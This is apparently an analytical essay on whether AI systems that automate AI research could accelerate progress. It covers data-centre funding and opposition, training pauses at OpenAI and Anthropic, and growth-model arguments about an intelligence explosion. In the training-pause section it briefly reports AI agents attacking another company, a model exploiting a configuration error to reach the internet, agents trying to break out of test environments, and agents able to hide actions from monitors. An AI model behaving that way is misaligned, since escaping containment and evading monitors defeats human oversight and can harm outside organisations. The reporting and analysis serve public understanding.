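People also decide how much hardware artificial researchers get. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the largest American technology companies expected to spend over $800 billion on data centres and AI during the year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Investors provide this money because they expect people and firms to buy what the systems produce. If AI raises output, some of that output can pay for more hardware, but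 somebody has to choose to invest it.

Land and electricity require permission as well as money. Heatmap News found that developers had cancelled at least $260 billion of American data-centre projects in 2026 after local opposition, about half of it between July and September. Other trackers give different totals:

| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
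| Heatmap | January to early October | Cancelled after sustained opposition | not given | at least $260 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September | Cancelled after sustained opposition | not given | about $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September | Stopped after community pushback | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

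*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) is the source for Relae's figures. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) are the sources for Data Center Watch's. Heatmap's third-quarter total is twice Relae's, so the exact amount is uncertain. The increase is clearer, since Relae counted 16 stopped projects, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

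These totals don't directly measure lost computing power, because a company can move a project to another town or country, and some proposals would have failed anyway. The cancelled sums would also have been spent over several years, so comparing them with one year's $800 billion exaggerates their importance. Opposition doesn't always succeed. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) describes a $16 billion project in Saline, Michigan, where construction began weeks after residents voted against it.

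Still, resistance has grown quickly. *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (Random Lengths News, 2026) cites an August poll in which 75% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home. Opinion had been evenly split a year before. Texas and New York have imposed moratoriums that stall further projects, and after the November elections Planetizen reported that some leading House Democrats wanted a national one. The supply of artificial researchers therefore already depends partly on voters who have no interest in how fast AI research goes.

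### Who decides whether training continues?

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July, and a forthcoming model looked capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and admitted to significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

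OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of the company's test environments and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

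Trust was missing in both cases. Employers can usually rely on human researchers not to attack other organisations, because people have reputations, contracts and a fear of prison. AI agents need some other assurance. OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used for the activity it covers, Help Net Security reports, so a fixed budget buys about a sixth less of that activity. If that percentage stays constant, monitoring lowers the amount of research without changing its long-run growth rate. If more capable systems need proportionately more supervision, the percentage could keep rising. Outside reviewers also found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitors, but OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaw.

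No accident preceded Anthropic's slowdown. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had put off the first and most expensive stage of training its next model from November until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments continued, and UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security work.

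Outsiders cannot check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already mentioned the delay. The blog accepts that something was probably postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends.

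A single delay of six weeks makes every later model six weeks late and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Another part of the announcement could matter more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A wait of this kind recurs with every generation, so it takes up a larger share of the cycle as generations become shorter. This table gives the growth rate as a percentage of what it would be with no wait, if each generation brings the same proportional improvement and all progress stops during the wait:

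| Time between generations without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working in the meantime. But if each generation relied on help from the previous one, a fixed wait would set a minimum time between generations, however fast the artificial researchers became. This would have little effect on growth at the current pace but would greatly limit the rapid acceleration that some people expect.

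Competition works against such limits. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 days to investors who want new models quickly. This explanation is an inference about motives, but both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that they fall behind competitors when they slow down. OpenAI's leaders responded the same day by proposing evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. As of early December 2026, neither company's proposal was law, and Anthropic had said it would extend its delay if its security was not good enough by January.

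Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does, because regulation or slow adoption can keep people in jobs that machines could do. The same distinction applies to funding and permission. An AI system may one day choose investments or assess planning applications better than people can, but it would make those decisions only if the people who now have that authority gave it to the system.

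## What do growth models predict when researchers can be manufactured?

In standard growth models, artificial researchers make a technology accelerate if each doubling of it takes less than twice as much research as the one before. On past data, chips easily meet this condition, the US economy falls well short of it, and AI software may or may not meet it. If the condition isn't met, growth slows unless something outside the feedback loop between research and technology, such as the amount of computing hardware, keeps growing.

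### The informal arguments

The British statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

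His argument shows how improvement could continue without people, but not that it would be fast or go far. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none is as much as 22% better than the first. To predict an explosion, we also need to know how much improvement a given amount of design work brings as the machines get better.

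The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Turing's Prophecy*, relied on the historical trend instead. He noted that calculators and computers since 1890 form an essentially straight line on a logarithmic chart. The trend had continued through the change from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes and then chips, and he expected it to continue after chips too. In later writing he treated machine intelligence as the next stage of the same process, so exponential growth would continue whether humans or machines did the research.

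The technology in Kurzweil's chart changed several times, but the researchers were always people, and their number grew, so the chart can't show what happens with a different kind of researcher. His figures for computer memory also don't quite fit a straight line. They imply that memory per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years between 1948 and the mid-1970s, and about every 1.4 years over the next two decades.

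Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a well-known writer on AI risk, drew a more dramatic conclusion in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). If human researchers double the speed of chips every two years, artificial researchers running on those chips would also need two years of their own time for each doubling. But after the first doubling, they would do two years of work in one calendar year. The next doubling would take six months, the one after three months, and all the remaining doublings would be over within four years of the start.

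Leitl (1996) disputed the trend itself. In *Re: extropians-digest*, a mailing list reply from that November, he wrote that computing was already close to saturation and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. He was too pessimistic about chips as a whole, since transistor counts kept doubling about every two years for at least another decade.

The weaker part of Yudkowsky's argument is its premise that two years of work always produces a doubling, which assumes constant research productivity (β = 0). But Bloom and colleagues found that chip research productivity had fallen 18-fold by 2014.

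For chips, correcting this mistake changes little. With a β of 0.2, each doubling takes about 15% more research than the last. Researchers who think twice as fast more than make up for that, so the doublings take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, for a total of 4.7 years instead of 4. But if ideas became harder to find as quickly as they do in the whole economy, where β is about 3.1, each doubling would take almost nine times as much research as the last. The second doubling would then take more than eight years, and the third about 37.

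(These figures set λ to 1. That is reasonable for researchers who become faster rather than more numerous, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work, but it ignores any time spent waiting for factories and experiments.)

Yudkowsky later took falling returns seriously. In his 2008 blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he used an investor to explain what counts as a feedback loop. Buying one bond raises the investor's income once, but a loop requires higher earnings to keep increasing earning power. Faster computers have helped human chip designers for decades, but they haven't multiplied the designers. If the designers are programs running on the chips, every improvement to the chips increases all the research that goes into the next one.

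In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a system gains by using thought to improve itself. He reviewed evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs. Natural selection, for example, did not seem to take longer and longer to produce each further increase in the intelligence of human ancestors. He did not claim the evidence was conclusive, and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves.

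### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function provides such a curve. A simple example comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought, a research organisation. A fixed set of computers runs one artificial researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, and the same computers can then run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the later doublings take:

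| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Number of researchers | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth slows | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Growth is exponential | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Growth accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows. Growth accelerates in the last row because the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

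For the general case, suppose that the amount of hardware is fixed and that research effort is proportional to A, the efficiency of the software. Replacing R with A in the idea production function gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the technology improves if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1. Growth stays exponential only if r is exactly 1.

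In the earlier sections, A could be any convenient measure of performance. Here it must be measured so that doubling it doubles research effort. Scoring chips by the square of their transistor count would halve β, but doubling that score would raise research effort by only 41%, so the condition for acceleration would not change.

Solving the equation gives the level of technology after t years:

level after t years ÷ starting level = (1 − (λ−β) × g₀ × t)^(−1/(λ−β))

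where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If λ is larger than β, the term in brackets reaches zero after 1/((λ−β) × g₀) years, and the level of technology becomes infinite.

This table shows three cases with λ = 1 and a starting growth rate of 100% a year, or a doubling about every eight months. That rate is close to Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly language models became more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023.

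| Years | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 2 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 400 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 | Infinite | 7.4 | 3 |

With β = 2, growth is linear. The technology gains the same amount every year, so its yearly growth rate falls from 100% to 33% in two years. After six months, though, the values in the three columns are still close.

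### What the infinity means

No technology can become infinitely good, so the model must stop applying before its output becomes infinite. The equation holds λ and β constant at every level of technology, but a fixed amount of hardware can do only so much, whatever software it runs. As the software approaches that limit, r must fall to zero. The useful prediction is that doubling times shrink for as long as r stays above 1, though the equation can't be used to calculate how long that would be.

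The equation also assumes that each improvement takes effect immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds the delay between making an improvement and having a successor system that benefits from it. The delay does not change the threshold, but it limits how fast gains can compound. If r is 2 and the development cycle lasts six months, a small gain can at most double every six months, however much research fits into each cycle.

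In his version of the condition, only the part of an improvement that reaches the next system counts. If half of the gain is lost in testing and deployment, r has to be above 2 for growth to be self-reinforcing.

Burtsev's model also implies that fast progress is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A company can speed up its research by buying more computers or hiring more people, but this affects both the feedback and the rate at which ideas get harder to find, leaving the balance between them unchanged. A system that has just crossed the threshold may also look for some time like one that is merely improving quickly.

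### How growth could stay exponential

If the feedback loop has no outside inputs, steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests that people might keep growth close to that point anyway by restricting AI research when it seemed too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed their rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. People would then set the growth rate even if they no longer did any of the research.

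A more ordinary way to keep growth exponential is to keep adding hardware. Suppose that the number of artificial researchers depends on both the efficiency of the software and the amount of hardware, and that the hardware grows by a constant percentage a year. If r is below 1, software growth settles at

growth rate of software = r/(1−r) × growth rate of hardware

At r = 0.5, software improves as fast as the hardware grows, and at r = 0.8 it improves four times as fast. The feedback increases the effect of each addition of hardware, but it can't keep growth steady if the hardware stops growing.

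Trammell and Korinek derive the same result for the whole economy, where population growth takes the place of hardware. With r = 1/3, technology grows a third as fast as the population if people do the research and half as fast if machines do it. If the population grows 1% a year, automating research would therefore raise long-run technology growth from 0.33% to only 0.5% a year.

Growth could be much faster in the meantime. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many researchers as the world has now. The total capacity of those chips had been doubling about every ten months. If research effort kept doubling at that rate, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for λ and β imply that technology would eventually grow about 26% a year, compared with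 1.25% in their original example. That growth would last only as long as the hardware boom, but the US spends less than 2% of its GDP on information-processing equipment, so spending has room to rise.

### Estimates of r

| Technology | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 5 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Whole economy | About 1/3 | Bloom and colleagues |
| Whole economy, allowing for falling researcher ability | About 3/5 | Ekerdt and Wu |
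| Logic problem solvers | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming, a form of optimisation | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |

Taken literally, the figure for chips implies that if artificial researchers took over chip research at its historical growth rate of 35% a year, and their number rose in proportion to transistors per chip, chips would become infinitely good in about 3.6 years. This assumes that chip research alone drives progress in chips and that new chips replace old ones at once, but the industry also draws on advances elsewhere and has to build factories for each new generation.

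In a similar calculation for the economy, growth slows. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's values, technology would reach 2.0 times its starting level after a century if research effort rose in proportion to technology. That is only slightly more than the 1.8 times it would reach with a constant number of human researchers.

Trammell and Korinek give reasons why r could be higher for machines than for the people in this record. Extra computing power could go into one larger, better-integrated system instead of more separate researchers, so λ might be higher. Artificial researchers might also be able to consider larger combinations of existing ideas, which would lower β. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

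### Is AI software above the threshold?

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho produced the estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, and discuss the methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they measured how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. They then fitted the idea production function to that record, using the number of researchers in the field to measure research effort.

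For computer vision, their central estimate of r is 1.4 and the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data favour acceleration without ruling out a slowdown. The true uncertainty is wider, because the number of researchers may be a poor measure of effort, for example if the average researcher has become better or worse.

Forethought also roughly estimates r for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems. American employment in computer programming and the number of computer science degrees both grew by around 7% a year. If research effort grew at the same rate, r would be about 4. Neither directly measures research on algorithms, and Forethought treats the figure with particular caution.

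For AI software as a whole, Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This is higher than the computer vision estimate because faster ways of running models, better ways of using trained models, and entirely new abilities multiply the gains from better training. Forethought allows up to a doubling of r for the first two and another doubling for new abilities, but both factors are judgements rather than measurements.

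The past estimates also cover a period when AI researchers had more computing power every year, and some of the software progress may have depended on running more and larger experiments. Forethought therefore lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for artificial researchers with a fixed amount of hardware. The range now includes both acceleration and a marked slowdown, and its lower end is based on a guess about how much experiments matter.

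Another problem is that Epoch AI mostly measured how efficiently developers could *train* a model to a given standard, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on how efficiently they can *run* it. The two have probably improved at similar rates. A developer can also use the compute saved by more efficient training to build a more capable model instead of running more copies of an old one.

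The two ends of the range lead to very different rates of progress. Suppose that AI software is doubling every month when machines take over the research completely. With r = 3, which is within Forethought's original range, the next doublings after the first month would take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days, and all later doublings would be complete by day 81. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so progress slows from the start.

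### What if people still do some of the work?

The calculations so far assume that machines do all the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, analyses what happens when machines do only part of it. In the paper's model, people or machines have to perform many different tasks, and being very good at one can't fully make up for being slow at another.

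Suppose that a research project requires 100 equally demanding tasks. If machines do 90 of them at almost no cost, human researchers can concentrate on the other 10. The same people can then complete ten times as many projects, but no more, however good the machines become, because the tasks that still need people are weak links that limit the whole project. If automation stops there, research effort rises tenfold once and technology growth eventually returns to its old rate.

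If automation continues, research effort can grow exponentially with a constant number of human researchers. Each time the share of tasks that need people halves, the same people can complete twice as many projects. If machines take over 4% of the remaining tasks every year, research effort grows about 4% a year. That matches the growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, so technology would continue to grow 1.25% a year. After a century, people would be doing only about 2% of the original tasks, but the steady growth would still depend on their work.

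This is probably the clearest model of how artificial researchers could continue the old trend without accelerating it. That result requires automation to proceed at a particular pace, however, and nothing in the model guarantees that it will. Once machines can do every task, the weak links disappear and the outcome depends on r again.

Automating research can also reduce firms' incentive to pay for it. An inventor usually profits from an improvement only until a competitor makes a better one, so if improvements arrive faster, each earns money for a shorter time. Trammell and Korinek describe a version of the Aghion model in which automating part of research makes growth *slower* for this reason. AI speeds up one stage of development, which shortens the monopoly that firms would earn by investing in the other stage.

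### Linked sectors and reinvested output

Better technology also raises output, and people can use the extra output to buy more machines. This second feedback can make growth accelerate even when r is below 1.

Suppose that output is proportional to A × K^α, where K is the stock of machines and other capital, and α (alpha) measures how much production depends on them. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% directly. Part of that output pays for more machines, which raise output further, and so on. The total increase is about 1/(1−α)%, or 1.5% if α is one-third. If machines do all the research and their number grows with output, a condition that Trammell and Korinek take from the Aghion paper becomes

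α > 1 − r

With r = 1/3 for the whole economy, growth can become explosive only if α is above two-thirds, and today it is about one-third. Automating research alone would therefore not be enough, but automating much of ordinary production as well could make growth explosive despite steeply falling returns to research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with links between fields of research. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

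A simplified example with two fields shows why the links matter. Suppose that better software and better chips both increase the number of artificial researchers, who work in both fields. If only software research is automated and chips stay fixed, r for software has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. If both fields are fully automated, the two values of r only have to add up to more than 1. So if r is 0.6 in each field, progress would slow down with only one field automated but accelerate with both.

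Even a little automation in the second field can help if its returns are high. If artificial researchers contribute only 5% of chip research, its r of 5 counts for 0.25. Software then needs an r of just over 0.75, instead of 1, to reach the threshold.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues found that growth became infinite within six years. This result requires full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in the other sectors. The six years start only once those conditions hold, so the result is not a forecast of when a growth explosion will occur. The result also requires the returns to research implied by recent trends to continue at levels of technology far beyond any at which those returns have been measured.

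Weak links could change the result, because a small amount of automation achieves little if every project still has to wait for people. Davidson and colleagues report that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth as long as further tasks are automated fast enough, so the outcome depends on the speed of automation, as in the Aghion model. Tom Davidson also co-wrote the Forethought study, so its optimistic conclusions about software returns are not fully independent of this simulation.

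The same arithmetic applies to companies that learn from each other. Suppose each unit of progress at an AI company leads to 0.6 units of further progress there and 0.5 at its only competitor, and progress at the competitor has the same effects in reverse. Neither company can sustain acceleration alone, but together they exceed the threshold, because each unit leads to 1.1 new ones. Burtsev shows that this can happen in a network of any size. Secrecy between AI companies could therefore prevent an acceleration that sharing research would have caused.

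### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that predictions of an intelligence explosion, in which self-improving AI systems quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, depend on implausible assumptions about growth. He says that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence and that its best-known philosophical defenders have not provided it.

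David Chalmers, one of these defenders, assumed in 2010 that an increase in a machine's intelligence would bring at least a proportional increase in its ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find, so each machine would face a harder design problem than the last, even if it were a better designer. Among other evidence, he cites the 18-fold increase in the research needed to sustain Moore's law.

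The objection is right about Good's argument and Yudkowsky's original one, both of which ignore rising difficulty. But rising difficulty doesn't rule out acceleration. In the record Thorstad cites, transistors per chip doubled about 22 times while research effort doubled only about four times. If research effort had risen in proportion to transistor counts, it would have far outpaced the difficulty. The figures for the whole economy support Thorstad much better, because in them difficulty rose faster than technology improved.

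Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to increase it. In fields such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear improvements in performance. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, makes the same argument on its blog with a chart of computer chess ratings. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while both computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

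Whether that progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of their games, or odds of 1.8 to 1. At 200 points the odds are about 3 to 1, and at 400 they are 10 to 1. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds.

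The feedback loop depends on how much research a system can do, which neither ratings nor odds measure. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many copies, even if no copy is more intelligent. Thorstad's evidence would still be important if progress depended on a few extremely capable researchers, because more copies might then add very little (a low λ in the equation).

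A harder objection to answer is that growth would have to continue for a long time. A thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, and r would have to stay above 1 for most of them to sustain the acceleration. Forethought replies that there is no good reason to expect the limits of software to be only slightly above human level. People differ widely in ability, for example, and training a leading AI system takes far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. This is a reasonable argument that software has plenty of room to improve, but r could fall below 1 long before software reached its limit if the remaining improvements became too hard to find.

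Thorstad's other objections concern physical limits and steps in research that machines can't speed up. Even if he is right that there will be no explosion, AI could still improve very quickly for a while. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling time of one month, the software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year, even though progress slows throughout.

That example depends on how much progress speeds up when artificial researchers first take over. Forethought estimates that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, so a doubling time of one month means progress six times as fast. This takes about 11 times as much research effort if λ is 0.75, and about 390 times as much if λ is 0.3. The historical data don't determine which value of λ is closer to the truth.

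## What could stop artificial researchers from sustaining the growth?

Even a very large number of artificial researchers could run short of other things they need, such as computers for experiments, work they can divide among themselves, and time for physical tests. They may also still need people for some tasks. Most of these limits would slow progress or keep it from accelerating, but exponential growth would end only if something essential stopped growing, or grew too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research.

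Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that fully automating AI research could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that returns to research stay at recently measured levels and that no other bottleneck appears. They find the evidence on most of the possible bottlenecks mixed or missing. The paper's 22 authors include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, so it isn't an independent check on their earlier work for Forethought.

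### Computing power for experiments

Researchers often can't tell whether a new AI training method works until they try it, so their research uses computing power as well as thought. Artificial researchers would make thought abundant, but if the number of computers stayed fixed, progress would depend on how well extra thought could substitute for more computing power.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily computing and researchers can replace each other. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company will use about σ% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and researchers can make up for scarce computing by, for example, choosing their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra thought eventually achieves almost nothing without more computing.

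This table shows how much effective research effort rises if computing stays fixed and the two inputs are equally important at the start:

| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 100-fold | 2.0-fold | 10-fold | 35-fold |
| 900-fold | 2.0-fold | 30-fold | 300-fold |
| Unlimited | 2-fold | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to self-improving software. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier. But if β were negative, a constant number of human researchers could also have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

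One estimate of σ is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies' use of computing per employee rose more than proportionately. This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make computing and employees good substitutes.

The result reverses if research depends on the number of experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thought is useless without more experiments.

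Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio that a press report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the estimate of −0.10, because the number of near-frontier experiments depends on the ratio of research computing to training computing, and the assumption makes that ratio identical for every company and year. Once the calculation allows for training computing, only the number of employees is left to explain. A different way of calculating computing prices lowered the estimate of 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but not clearly different from it.

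A better answer would require knowing how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same computers could run a thousand times as many tests. That would speed up research once, but the ceiling would remain unless researchers kept getting better at predicting from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small experiments already work and that more research might improve them. They say settling the question will take more data.

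Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports guesses from five AI researchers, all current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were interviewed in March 2024. They imagined that their company had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in research labour. In this scenario, the copies had their own computers, and computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

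| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall | Gain from using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | More than from fixing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

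Most of them named running experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for computers. They disagreed about how much it would help to run smaller experiments. One pointed out that some techniques work only at large scale. Training with human feedback, for example, might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Forethought summarises the overall speed-up as 2 to 20 times. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's λ of 0.75, a 900-fold increase in research effort would speed up progress about 160-fold. For the same increase in effort, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times corresponds to a λ of only 0.10 to 0.44. Five people from Forethought's own professional networks are a weak basis for any estimate. But Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress, so their emphasis on computing is unlikely to come from general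 scepticism about AI.

If computing and thought are complements, software can still improve exponentially as long as the computing available for experiments grows exponentially. This growth is harder to sustain if useful experiments must also grow in step with the largest models. New hardware would then go to larger experiments instead of more of them, and research effort might not rise at all.

### Dividing the work

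The imaginary companies in those interviews had both more researchers and faster ones, but adding researchers doesn't have the same effect as speeding them up. Suppose one person takes 100 days to finish a project. Experiments that have to run one after another take 40 days, and thinking and coding take the other 60. Several researchers could share half of the thinking and coding.

| Researchers | Days to finish |
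|---|---|
| One at human speed | 100 |
| 30 at human speed | 71 |
| One who thinks 30 times as fast | 42 |
| 30 who think 30 times as fast | 41 |

Faster thinking shortens the steps that have to happen in order, while extra copies help only with work that can be divided among them. Neither can bring the project below 40 days without faster experiments. Extra copies could still improve the project in other ways, such as by looking for better experiments to run.

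In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models leave out limits on how much research can be done in parallel. A λ below 1 makes each extra researcher less useful, but it still implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

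In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work and combining the results, which he calls parallelization technology. This could be a simulator that lets engineers test many factory layouts at once, or software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right.
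- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still accelerates, though less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make it rise indefinitely.

In a simplified example, each doubling of technology makes further progress twice as hard but quadruples the number of artificial researchers.

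| Growth in the number who can usefully work at once, per doubling of technology | Months for each of the first four doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold or more | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Growth accelerates |
| 2.8-fold | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Growth accelerates less quickly |
| 2-fold | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Growth is exponential |
| 1.4-fold | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth slows |

(The last row isn't one of Trammell's three cases, but it follows from the same reasoning.)

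All four rows have the same returns to research in the usual sense. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. If so, historical estimates of r can't show which row is right, because they come from a period when the other limit rarely mattered.

He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but considers the usual evidence for it incomplete. Artificial researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, so he thinks the switch from people to machines could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. To measure the limit, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and recording when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

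### Copies that make the same mistakes

Adding artificial researchers would also help less if they all thought alike. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with 100 copies of Albert Einstein than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Suppose that a group of researchers estimate how promising an idea is and average their answers. If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is c, the average of N estimates is as accurate as the average of

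N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

independent ones. If c is 0.05, 100 researchers are worth about 17 independent ones. If c is 0.5, 100 copies are worth only two, and so are a million. These correlations are invented, and they matter for judgement more than for routine work, which identical copies can still divide among themselves.

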